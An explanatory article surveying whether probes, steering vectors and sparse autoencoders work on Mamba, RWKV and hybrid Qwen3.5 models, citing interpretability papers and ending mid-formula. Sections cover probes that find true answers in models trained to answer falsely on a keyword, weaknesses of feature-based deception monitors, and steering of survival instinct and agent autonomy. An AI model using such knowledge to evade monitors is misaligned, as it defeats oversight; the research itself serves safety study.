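# Do probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders work outside transformers?

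## What do these three tools do, and what is a residual stream?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. The list that a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. Interpretability researchers study activations to find out what information a network has extracted from its input and how it uses that information to produce its output. Three of their tools are common in AI safety research. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some concept from an activation. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to an activation while the network runs, to change what the network does. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks an activation into a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

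Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its defining component, attention, lets the computation at one token use information from other tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists as an open problem whether the field's tools and findings are specific to transformers or apply to neural networks in general. The tools could apply more generally, since none of their definitions mentions attention or words.

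### Reading, writing and taking apart

Write h for an activation, a vector of d numbers. A linear probe computes a score:

w·h + b

Here w is a vector of d weights, b is a constant, and the dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For a yes-or-no concept, a positive score means yes. Researchers find w and b by training on activations whose labels they know.

Steering replaces h with

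h + a·v

where v is the steering vector and the number a sets the strength and sign of the push. The commonest recipe for v is a difference of means: the average activation over inputs that show some behaviour, minus the average over inputs that do not. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, built their vectors this way from pairs of multiple-choice prompts, one ending in the answer that matched the behaviour and the other in the answer that did not. They usually kept a between −3 and 3.

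An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W·h + c)

ĥ = D·z

The encoder turns h into a longer vector z, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as ĥ, a weighted sum of the columns of D, which are the dictionary entries, or features. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

so the SAE pays for errors in the rebuilt activation and also for every bit of feature activity, at a price λ. One would rather charge for the number of active features directly, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that count is flat almost everywhere and gives training no slope to follow. The substitute has a loophole: the SAE could shrink all of z and lengthen the columns of D to compensate. Designers close it by fixing each column's length at one. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

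The same direction can be used both to read a network's activations and to change them. Suppose the activations have only two numbers, and that two favourable film reviews produce (3, 1) and (3, 3) while two hostile ones produce (1, 0) and (1, 2). The favourable mean is (3, 2) and the hostile mean is (1, 1), so the difference between them is v = (2, 1). This direction can also serve as a probe, with w = (2, 1) and b = −5.5, where b is chosen so that the point midway between the means scores zero. The probe classifies all four reviews correctly, since the favourable ones score 1.5 and 3.5 and the hostile ones −3.5 and −1.5.

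To write with the direction, we add v once to the hostile review at (1, 2). This moves it to (3, 3), the same point as one of the favourable reviews, and raises its score from −1.5 to 3.5. In general, adding a·v raises the score by a times w·v, which here is 5a.

The score had to rise whatever the rest of the network does with the activation, so that jump doesn't show that the edit affects the network's output. Suppose the next layer takes in only x − 2y, where x and y are the two numbers. It receives 1 − 4 = −3 before the edit and 3 − 6 = −3 after it, so the output doesn't change, even though the probe is perfect and the edit flips its prediction.

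Some researchers tune the push to each activation. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied an agent for a box-pushing puzzle and raised w·h to a chosen target and no further:

h + w·max(0, target − w·h) / ‖w‖²

With a target of 9, the review at (1, 2) moves to (3, 3), while one already at (3, 3) does not move. On hard puzzles, they saw no effect from their edits without this extra precision.

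### The residual stream

In a plain stack of layers, each layer replaces what came before it, so h(l+1) = F(h(l)). A transformer layer computes an update and adds it to its own input:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

The path that carries h(l) past the layer is a skip connection, and the running vector is the residual stream. Each layer has its own F. Follow the formula down to the bottom of the network and the activation at any depth turns out to be the embedded input plus the sum of everything the layers below have added. (Transformers also rescale activations along the way, a detail that the formula leaves out.)

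This is convenient for the tools because a steering vector added at layer 5 is still in the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. In a plain stack, the vector survives only in whatever form the next F gives it. But Barez and colleagues warn that middle layers can organise information quite differently from the last layer, even though they all share one stream.

F can be anything that returns a vector of the right size, such as attention, a convolution (a small filter slid across an image), or a recurrent layer, which carries a fixed-size memory, its recurrent state, from one time step to the next. Paulo and colleagues rely on this in their study of two recurrent language models, Mamba and RWKV. The tools they apply to these models include the tuned lens, which fits a linear map at each layer to predict the next token from that layer's activation. They argue that it needs residual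 blocks but nothing specific to transformers. Linear probes on image classifiers with skip connections partly inspired the tuned lens.

### Directions, and too many of them

A linear probe can only find a concept that lies along a direction, and adding a vector can only write such a concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks do store concepts this way. If so, projecting an activation onto a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction strengthens it. The weak form of the hypothesis covers only some concepts, while the strong form covers all of them and describes an activation as roughly a weighted sum of concept directions. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak form in results from probes, steering and SAEs. They cite two kinds of evidence against the strong form: representations that lie on curved surfaces,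 and features that spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers also disagree about whether the linearity comes from the training objective or from the residual stream itself.

A network with a thousand-dimensional activation presumably has more than a thousand features worth representing, but only a thousand directions can all be at right angles to one another. Superposition is the hypothesis that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

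Three features packed into a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, can interfere with each other. If only one is active, at strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero, so the features don't interfere. If two are active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Packing therefore works as long as few features are active at the same time, and the SAE's penalty is based on the same assumption. More dimensions help a great deal, because they leave room for many nearly perpendicular directions.

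The usual evidence for superposition is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for large language models. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, in which neurons came to respond to several features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Dictionary methods can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so a successful SAE does not prove that superposition is present.

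### Decodable, used, steerable

The x − 2y example had a perfect probe but no effect on the output. So we need to distinguish three kinds of result in any architecture. A concept is decodable if a probe can predict it from activations on fresh inputs. It is used if the network's own computation depends on it. It is steerable if editing it changes behaviour as the experimenter intended.

A probe on its own shows only that a concept is decodable. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with nothing downstream that picks it up. To test for use, researchers need a causal intervention: they change the activation and measure what happens to the output. One kind, amnesic probing, deletes the probe's direction:

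h − w·(w·h) / ‖w‖²

In the film example, this sends (3, 3) and (1, 2) to (−0.6, 1.2), and (3, 1) and (1, 0) to (0.2, −0.4). Each favourable review now coincides with a hostile one, so no later layer can use this activation to distinguish them. If the output changes, the network was using the information the edit removed; otherwise, it may have a second copy of that information elsewhere. Another kind of edit, activation patching, copies part of an activation from one run into another to test whether the output changes accordingly.

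Steering can also serve as a causal test of whether a network uses a concept, but the results can mislead. A network may depend on a concept and still break down when steered. Steering may also produce the wanted behaviour through a route that the network does not normally take. Barez and colleagues note that steering vectors built from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks. A vector's success in one test is therefore weak evidence of general control.

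In the Sokoban agent, a probe could be fairly accurate even when edits along its direction rarely worked. Taufeeque and colleagues scored their probes by F1, a measure of accuracy that runs to 100 and balances false alarms against misses. A probe for the next box scored 74.2, but edits along its direction changed the agent's action as intended in only 5.5% of cases. A probe for the direction in which each box would move scored 86.4, and the edits worked in 49.3% of cases. The success rates of the edits therefore differed ninefold, far more than the probe scores did. The 5.5% figure is ambiguous, because each edit changed only one square of the board and left contradictory information on the others.

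### When the probe does the work

Even decodability needs a check, because a flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked on ELMo, a language model made of LSTMs (an older kind of recurrent network), so the method originated outside transformers. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with the control task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

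A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could learn meaningless labels nearly as well. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points), perhaps because word identity is easier to extract from the first.

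Control tasks assume that random labels cannot already be present in the activation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. A prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the paper had suggested otherwise. The objection seems fair as far as it goes, because if an activation carries the word's identity, a good score on the control partly reflects the activation and cannot count wholly against the probe.

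A control is useful only if it tests for the shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict which activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a step comes. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same step. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an agent in a game, the equivalent shortcut might be the move number or the square on the board.

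### Four ways to leave the transformer

"Beyond transformers" can mean that a network has no attention, has no skip connections, does not process language, or was not trained to predict the next token. These properties vary independently, so a test of one may provide no evidence about the others. The table classifies nine systems by all four. Several are world models, networks that learn to predict how an environment changes, often after a given action.

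| System | What it is | Attention | Skip connections that add | Language | Next-token training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | State-space language model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GRU | Gated recurrent network | No | Not between layers | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| InceptionV1 | Convolutional image classifier | No | No | No | No: image labels |
| AlphaZero | Player of chess, shogi and Go | No | Yes | No | No: its own search results and game outcomes |
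| Sokoban ConvLSTM agent | Recurrent puzzle player | No | No | No | No: reward |
| MuZero | Game player with a learned model of the game | No | Yes | No | No: rewards, values and moves |
| Dreamer (versions 1 to 3) | Agent that practises inside a world model | No | Not in its recurrent core | No | No: observations, rewards and latent states |
| IRIS | World model for Atari games | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, on image tokens |
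| DIAMOND | World model for Atari games | None across time | Yes | No | No: removing noise from the next frame |

Mamba is a state-space model, meaning it updates its recurrent state by a mostly linear rule. *Mamba* (2023), the paper that introduced it, describes one block repeated with "standard normalization and residual connections", so it has the same kind of residual stream as a transformer. A GRU has no residual path from layer to layer, but its gate blends the old state with a new candidate at each time step, which is a rough analogue across time. InceptionV1 runs several filters in parallel and concatenates their outputs, without adding them to the input.

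The Sokoban agent has no residual stream in the sense used here, but it is the case most likely to mislead readers because its designers describe skip connections. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that these connections feed the encoded picture of the board to every layer, and the top layer's output back to the bottom layer at the next tick. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the same wiring. These connections only give layers extra inputs, and nothing adds a layer's input to its output.

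In DIAMOND, the residual blocks sit inside an image network that shrinks the picture and then enlarges it, so no single residual stream runs through the whole network. The model's memory is a stack of recent frames. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) reports that cross-attention did less well than this stack in an early trial.

Only one of the nine systems, IRIS, is a transformer. Four of the others (Mamba, AlphaZero, MuZero and DIAMOND) have a residual stream in at least part of the network. If steering works in Mamba, then it doesn't require attention, but it may still need skip connections or language. IRIS can be used to test whether language is needed, because it keeps the transformer architecture and the next-token objective but isn't trained on language. Evidence about networks with no residual stream has to come from the GRU, InceptionV1, the Sokoban agent or Dreamer.

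This now matters in practice because ordinary language models have begun to replace attention layers. Qwen3.5, a recent family of models with downloadable weights, uses recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet in place of many attention layers. Each of these recurrent layers keeps a matrix as its memory, and every token adds the product of two vectors to that matrix. Young (2026) points out in *WriteSAE* that an SAE trained on the residual stream has vectors as its dictionary entries, and these cannot replace a matrix-shaped update. In their usual form, the tools reach the memory only indirectly, through what the layer adds to the residual stream.

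## Do the tools work on the layer outputs of Mamba and RWKV?

The recurrent models Mamba and RWKV carry a fixed-size memory from token to token, whereas a transformer keeps a record of every earlier token. Like transformers, both models have layers that add to a residual stream, so researchers can train a probe, add a steering vector or fit an SAE there without changing the method. The results may not be as good as in transformers.

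### Inside the two layers

A Mamba model stacks copies of one block. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, set out what the block does for each token:

1. It multiplies the residual-stream vector h by a weight matrix.
2. A short convolution mixes the result with the same quantity from the few tokens just before.
3. A state-space model folds this mixture into the block's memory and reads out a vector s.
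4. On a separate path, a second matrix turns h into a gate g, which scales s entry by entry.
5. A third matrix, W_o, converts the gated vector back to the width of the stream, and the block adds the result to h.

Tokens exchange information only in steps 2 and 3. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, write out the third step. For one input channel x with memory m, it is

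m(t) = A(t) ⊙ m(t−1) + B(t)·x(t)

y(t) = C(t)·m(t) + D·x(t)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The block computes A, B and C afresh from each token. A and B both depend on a step size Δ: each entry of A is exp(−Δ·k) for some learned positive k, and B grows in proportion to Δ. With k = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the memory keeps 90% of its old content and the new token has little weight. With Δ = 2 it keeps only 14%, and the new token has twenty times as much weight as before. The block can therefore let one token pass almost unrecorded and let another overwrite most of what came earlier.

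An RWKV layer is laid out like a transformer layer, with two modules that each add their output to the stream. Time mixing takes the place of attention and moves information between tokens. In version 5 of RWKV, each token adds the product of two vectors, a key and a value, to a matrix whose older contents fade; version 4 uses vectors instead of a matrix. Channel mixing does much the same job as a transformer's MLP, the feed-forward network that follows attention. Mamba does the work of both modules in one block, so it needs about twice as many layers for a given size.

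### Reading predictions and suppressed answers

Paulo and colleagues ran the first broad test of the tools on Mamba and RWKV. One tool was the tuned lens, which improves on an older method, the logit lens. The logit lens applies a model's final output step directly to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. The tuned lens first transforms the activation with a map learned for that layer. The team trained tuned lenses for Mamba models of three sizes and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.

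Mamba's early layers did worse, and a lens applied to them often just returned the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. A transformer can share that design, so the weakness probably isn't caused by recurrence.

The lens only recovers what the model is about to output. For safety, it matters more whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that has learned to give a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba 2.8b on eleven tasks so that it answered correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and made systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They did the same with BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same text. They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions, so a good probe had to disagree with the model's output and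 handle harder questions than it was trained on.

The scores below are averages over the eleven tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Probe | Mamba 2.8b | BTLM-3b |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search (no labels), Alice prompts | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrast-consistent search (no labels), all prompts | 0.54 | 0.54 |

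Mamba did at least as well as the transformer with every method. For logistic regression on paired statements, the main results give Mamba 0.76 and the transformer 0.52, but the 0.52 is probably a misprint because the transformer's task-by-task scores in the appendix average 0.71.

Scores also varied widely around the averages, depending on the task. In Mamba, the difference-of-means probe scored 0.98 on sentiment but 0.49 on modular arithmetic and 0.52 on squaring. The transformer's probe was also near chance on the last two tasks. On modular arithmetic, there may have been little for the probe to detect, because Mamba itself scored only 0.59 on the hard questions when it was supposed to answer correctly. This explanation is less convincing for squaring, where Mamba scored 0.77.

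Paulo and colleagues also built an anomaly detector that doesn't need the right answer. It collects the probe's scores at all layers, learns their normal pattern from easy Alice prompts, and measures how far a new prompt departs from it. It separated hard Alice prompts from hard Bob prompts slightly better in the transformer, with scores of 0.81 to 0.85, than in Mamba, with scores of 0.76 to 0.82. Both results concern models that learned to answer falsely when a prompt contains a keyword. A model that deceives to achieve a goal might represent the truth differently, whatever its architecture.

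### Do the dictionaries match?

SAEs allow a broader comparison than probes because they learn thousands of features that nobody has to choose in advance. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 24,576 features each on the residual streams of Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, a small open transformer. Both models were trained on the same text and have residual streams 768 numbers wide.

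Wang and colleagues ran a million tokens through Pythia and Mamba. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity correlated with it most closely. These best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. To find out how much of the shortfall from 1 came from the architecture, they repeated the search with the architecture held fixed. Two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed gave 0.76, and two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model gave 0.81. By this measure, replacing attention with a state-space model lowers the average correlation by about 0.02 more than retraining the same transformer does. Mamba's correlation may be slightly inflated because it has twice as many layers, which gave the search twice as many candidates. When they compared single neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity.

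Matched features also sat at similar relative depths, with Pythia's layer l usually corresponding to Mamba's layer 2l. A repeat with a small RWKV model gave slightly lower figures. But the correlations are weaker evidence about complex concepts. Pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly respond to a single token or word part, and any two models given the same text could be expected to have such features. More abstract features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and most of those below 0.2 were uninterpretable.

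Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* that 99.98% of Mamba-130m's features align with a feature in Pythia-70m. They recorded only whether each feature was active on each of 10 million tokens, and called two features aligned if their Jaccard similarity exceeded 0.35. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is.

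That is a low threshold, since two features that are each active on 1,000 tokens would reach a similarity of 0.35 by coinciding on about 519 of them. The best pair in the study reached 0.41, or about 583 of 1,000. Nagaraj and colleagues drew their categories from the observed scores and acknowledge that they had no baseline of random pairs. Chance could produce high scores if the features are active often enough. For example, two unrelated features that are each active on 52% of tokens would have a similarity of 0.35.

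The narrow range is another reason for doubt. All 12,288 best matches lie between 0.23 and 0.41, whereas single-token features like those Wang and colleagues found should overlap almost completely. This may be because many of the Mamba features are weakly active on a large share of all text, and the method counts any activation above zero. Data on how often each feature is active would show whether this is the case.

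The two models are also poorly matched. Mamba-130m has nearly twice as many parameters as Pythia-70m, so it may have features that Pythia lacks, which would lower the scores. But Pythia's SAE has 32,768 features, so each Mamba feature has more chances of a good match, which raises the scores. The net effect is unknown. Wang and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of similarity, although its main result looks less impressive.

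Nagaraj and colleagues also describe "junk drawer" features, based on one pair of features. The Pythia feature responds to the line break after a time of day in Wikipedia tables. Its Mamba counterpart responds to those tables and also to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and a capitalised fragment of Spanish. They suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces unrelated oddities to share a feature. But the SAE reads the residual stream, not the recurrent memory, and the residual stream is wider in this Mamba than in this Pythia. They concede that Mamba's smaller SAE dictionary could produce the same mixture by itself.

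If such features were common, they would make monitoring harder. For example, an alarm based on a feature that responded to both attempted deception and web addresses would go off on ordinary links. Raising the alarm's threshold could cause an operator to miss real attempts, and suppressing the feature would also change how the model handles links. A larger SAE might separate the two meanings, so anyone monitoring a Mamba model should try one before blaming the architecture.

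### Following facts and names through Mamba

Matching activity doesn't show that the two kinds of model use their features alike, which takes causal interventions to test. Sharma and colleagues used activation patching on Mamba-2.8b and on a Pythia model of the same size. They ran a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, for which the answer is basketball, and a second prompt with Pelé in his place. They then copied one activation at a time from the first run into the second. The effect of each copy is

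(p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

where each p is the probability of "basketball". A value of 1 means that the single activation restored the original answer completely.

Across 400 facts, two places mattered in Mamba: the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Earlier work had found the same pattern in GPT models. In transformers, however, the MLPs have strong effects at the subject's last token but not at the prompt's last token, and Sharma and colleagues found no part of the Mamba block that specialises in this way.

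Sharma and colleagues could still rewrite facts in Mamba using ROME, a method that makes a small change to one weight matrix so that the activation for a chosen subject produces a new answer. For instance, it might make a model answer that Emmanuel Macron is president of England. ROME worked over a range of early and middle layers in Mamba, and best on W_o, the matrix whose output goes into the residual stream. The edits generally held when the question was reworded and didn't change answers about similar subjects. Sharma and colleagues also replaced the computation that leads from a subject to its answer with a single linear map. The map got more than half of the facts right for a similar number of relation types in both models tested, 10 of 26 in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia.

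One technique worked only partly on Mamba. In a transformer, a researcher can cut the attention link from one token to another and see whether the answer changes. Mamba has no such link, because its convolution and memory blend tokens together. Sharma and colleagues could only block information from a token to all later tokens at once. This showed that information about the subject moves forward in particular layers, but it could not show which later token receives it.

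Ensign and Garriga-Alonso traced a different task in Mamba-370m. In a typical prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, then Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone. The text stops just before the recipient's name, and the model should predict "Lucas". They found that layer 39 of 48 is a bottleneck. They blocked the movement of information between tokens in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time until the model could do the task again. Layer 39 was always one of the layers they had to restore.

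They then tested whether they could change the name. Just before layer 39's memory, they took the average activation for each name and computed

x − (average for the old name) + (average for the new name)

This is a steering vector for replacing one name with another, and it made the model favour the new name in more than 95% of cases. Names in the first sentence were interchangeable wherever they appeared, but the averages did not transfer well between first and second mentions. So the model's representation of a name is linear, but it also depends on whether the name has appeared before.

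The edit had to go one token after the name, because layer 39's convolution shifts each name forward by one position. Wang and colleagues found the same shift in another task. After a sequence such as "A B … A", language models tend to predict "B". Transformers do this with two attention heads. One records at each token which token came before it, and the other uses that record to find what followed the earlier "A". In Mamba-130M, patching pointed mainly to the memory at layer 17. The convolution there combines "A" and "B", and the pair enters the memory at the token after "B". Neither team can explain the delay, but it means that a probe or an edit inside a Mamba block may need to go one token later than expected.

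### Steering behaviour

Paulo and colleagues tried to change seven behaviours with difference-of-means vectors: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), hallucination, myopic reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. They used multiple-choice questions with two options and measured how much each vector changed the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour.

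Steering changed Mamba 2.8b's multiple-choice answers most on survival instinct, by about 0.15, and those of the transformer BTLM-3b most on hallucination, by about 0.2. It hardly changed sycophancy in either model, so the failure in Mamba can't be attributed to its lack of attention. RWKV-v5 7b responded less than Llama-2-7b-chat on some behaviours, but more predictably; stronger steering of Llama sometimes had less effect. This comparison is weaker because the two models were trained on different data. All these figures come from whichever layer worked best, and a change in multiple-choice answers may not carry over to what a model writes or does.

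Later work also used steering to make state-space models more capable. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks from multiplying selected activations by 2 or 5. In Mamba-130M, the selection covered 668 of 768 candidates, so the edit amplifies most of a layer rather than pushing it towards a concept. The result is evidence that these models can tolerate strong edits, but it provides little evidence about whether steering can control their behaviour.

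The most relevant test for current systems comes from a hybrid model. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers in a repeating pattern of three recurrent layers and one attention layer. Yap trained SAEs on the residual stream at nine points, then trained linear probes on the SAE features to predict five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. Multiplying a probe's weights by the SAE's dictionary turned the probe into a steering vector:

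v = D·w

Here D is the SAE's decoder and w holds the probe's weight for each feature. Yap tested the vectors in 50 scenarios in which the model, acting as an agent, could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help. At strength 2, the autonomy vector cut requests for help from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Above strength 5, the model stopped making tool calls.

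Two of the other traits show that an accurate probe does not guarantee a useful steering vector. Probes for risk calibration and tool use used the same SAE and explained 79.5% and 79.2% of the variation in their labels. The vector from the tool-use probe increased tool use. The vector from the risk-calibration probe only suppressed activity, leaving 70% of scenarios with no tool calls, so it could not be used to steer risk calibration in this model.

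Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly move the model along a single axis, from deferring to the user to acting independently. This pattern may look stronger than it is because a scenario counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user for help and as deferential if it asked at least once, which makes the two scores exact opposites by definition.

The autonomy vector worked when Yap added it while the model processed the prompt, but had no detectable effect when he added it only while the model generated its reply. Yap takes this to mean that the model settles on asking or acting while it processes the prompt, and that the recurrent layers carry the decision forward. Without the same test on a pure transformer, we can't tell whether recurrence plays any part. Either way, steering an agent only while it generates its reply may not restrain it.

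Yap's traits concern how much an agent does without permission, but they don't include refusal of harmful requests or deception. Paulo and colleagues probed for false answers, which is closer to deception, but they used a pure Mamba model less than a tenth the size of Yap's hybrid. The probes worked, which is a reason to try the same experiment on a large hybrid but doesn't show that it would succeed there.

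## Can a model's recurrent memory be read and edited directly?

Most of the experiments on Mamba, RWKV and Qwen read or changed the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream. The layer's recurrent memory is usually much larger than this vector, which contains only what the current token retrieves from that memory.

### A matrix that tokens write to and read from

In Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, each head (one of several copies of the mechanism that run in parallel) keeps a matrix S as its memory. Every token supplies three vectors, a key k, a value v and a query q, and two gates between 0 and 1. The update, which He, Xu and colleagues (2026) write out in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, has four steps:

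1. The forget gate α shrinks the old memory to α·S.
2. The key retrieves whatever the memory already holds under it: r = (α·S)ᵀk.
3. The layer adds the outer product β·k(v − r)ᵀ, where β is the write gate.
4. The query reads the new memory: o = Sᵀq.

An outer product turns two vectors into a matrix by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. If the memory starts empty, writing the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 3) with β = 1 gives a matrix with rows (2, 3) and (0, 0). A later query of (1, 0) returns (2, 3), and a query of (0, 1) returns (0, 0).

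A transformer's attention layer instead stores each earlier token's key and value as a separate entry in a cache. This cache grows with the text, while the recurrent layer's matrix stays the same size (*Gated DeltaNet-2*, 2026). In Qwen3.5-0.8B, each head's matrix has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. An attention head with keys and values of width 128 would store 256 numbers per token, so its cache would reach 16,384 numbers after 64 tokens.

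The recurrent memory is harder to edit than a transformer's cache, where a researcher can delete one token's entry and leave the others alone. The recurrent memory is a matrix that holds a running sum of writes rather than a separate entry for each token. At most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another, so the writes must overlap in a long text.

### Steering the memory

Paulo and colleagues tried the simplest edit, adding a vector to the recurrent state, which they call state steering. They built a difference-of-means vector from their multiple-choice prompts as before, but averaged recurrent states instead of residual-stream activations. State steering changed the answers of both Mamba and RWKV-v5. Steering the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect, though smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, and did slightly worse on Mamba's survival instinct.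 Paulo and colleagues suggest that activation steering already changes the state. This seems right, since each layer uses the residual stream to compute what it writes to the state.

State steering is convenient because the edit can be made once, at the last token before the reply, whereas activation steering adds its vector at every token of the reply. Paulo and colleagues took the difference between RWKV's states after "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it to the state after a request for a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French, but this one example doesn't show how often such edits work.

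He et al. intervene earlier, while the model is storing the prompt, to make it resist a user's unsupported claims but still use evidence. The model first identifies the words that express pressure and the words that carry evidence. The researchers then multiply the write gates of the pressure words by a factor below 1 and move the gates of the evidence words partway to 1. A gate of 0.6 might fall to 0.15 for a pressure word or rise to 0.8 for an evidence word. The gates work normally during the reply, but the altered memory carries over into it. This fits Yap's finding that steering a Qwen3.5 model during the prompt changed what it did afterwards.

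When a passage and the user supported different answers, Qwen3.5 chose the user's answer 22.5% of the time without the method and 5.5% with it. But the method edits the model's attention layers and recurrent memory at the same time, so we can't tell how much the memory edit contributed.

### A dictionary of writes

Neither method isolates a single stored item, which requires a dictionary whose entries have the same form as a write. An ordinary SAE could treat the matrix as a list of 16,384 numbers, but each dictionary entry would then be a whole matrix that might mix many writes. In Young's WriteSAE, each entry, or atom, is a rank-1 matrix abᵀ, the outer product of a vector a, which corresponds to the key, and a vector b, which corresponds to the value. Specifying an atom therefore takes only 256 numbers.

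Young trained WriteSAEs on the memories of Qwen3.5-0.8B, using 5,000 web passages. Each head had 2,048 atoms, with 32 active at a time. In the head that Young studied most, only 316 of the 2,048 atoms remained in use. One responds to punctuation next to list numbers, and another to fragments of proper nouns that the text has just introduced.

The main experiment is a replacement test. At a token where an atom is active, Young removes the model's own write, inserts the atom at the strength the SAE assigns it, and lets the model continue. Young compares this with deleting the write and scores both edits by KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities move from those of the unedited model, with 0 meaning no change. An atom does better than deletion if its score is lower.

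| Model | Positions tested | Atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (one head in each of three layers) | 4,851 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B (no forget gate) | 395 | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 600 | 48% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 6,591 | 45.3% |

An atom no better than deletion would beat it about half the time. By that standard, the test succeeded in two models and failed in three.

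Doing better than deletion is also a weak test. In layer 9 of the small Qwen model, the median divergence was 0.40 with the atom, 1.09 with deletion and 2.02 with a random atom. In layer 1, the atom only reduced it from 2.82 to 2.07. Even with the atom in place, the model's top choice for the next token changed about 40% of the time for a typical atom in layer 9. These large effects are hard to reconcile with another of Young's results, in which deleting every firing of the atoms most similar to the model's own writes raised its average loss by only 0.005 bits per token.

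It is also unclear whether WriteSAE's special shape was needed. Young trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened matrix and kept only the largest outer product from each reconstruction. This did as well as WriteSAE on the small Qwen model (91.36% against 91.25%), but WriteSAE scored 6.55 points higher on Mamba-2.

### How long an edit lasts

Suppose we add ε·abᵀ to the memory and a later token reads it. Young derives a formula for the change in a candidate word's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability:

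logit change ≈ ε · G · (a·q) · (b·u)

Here q is the later token's query, and u is the direction in the head's output that favours the candidate word. G is the product of all the forget gates since the edit. The later writes cancel because, to a first approximation, they are the same with and without the edit.

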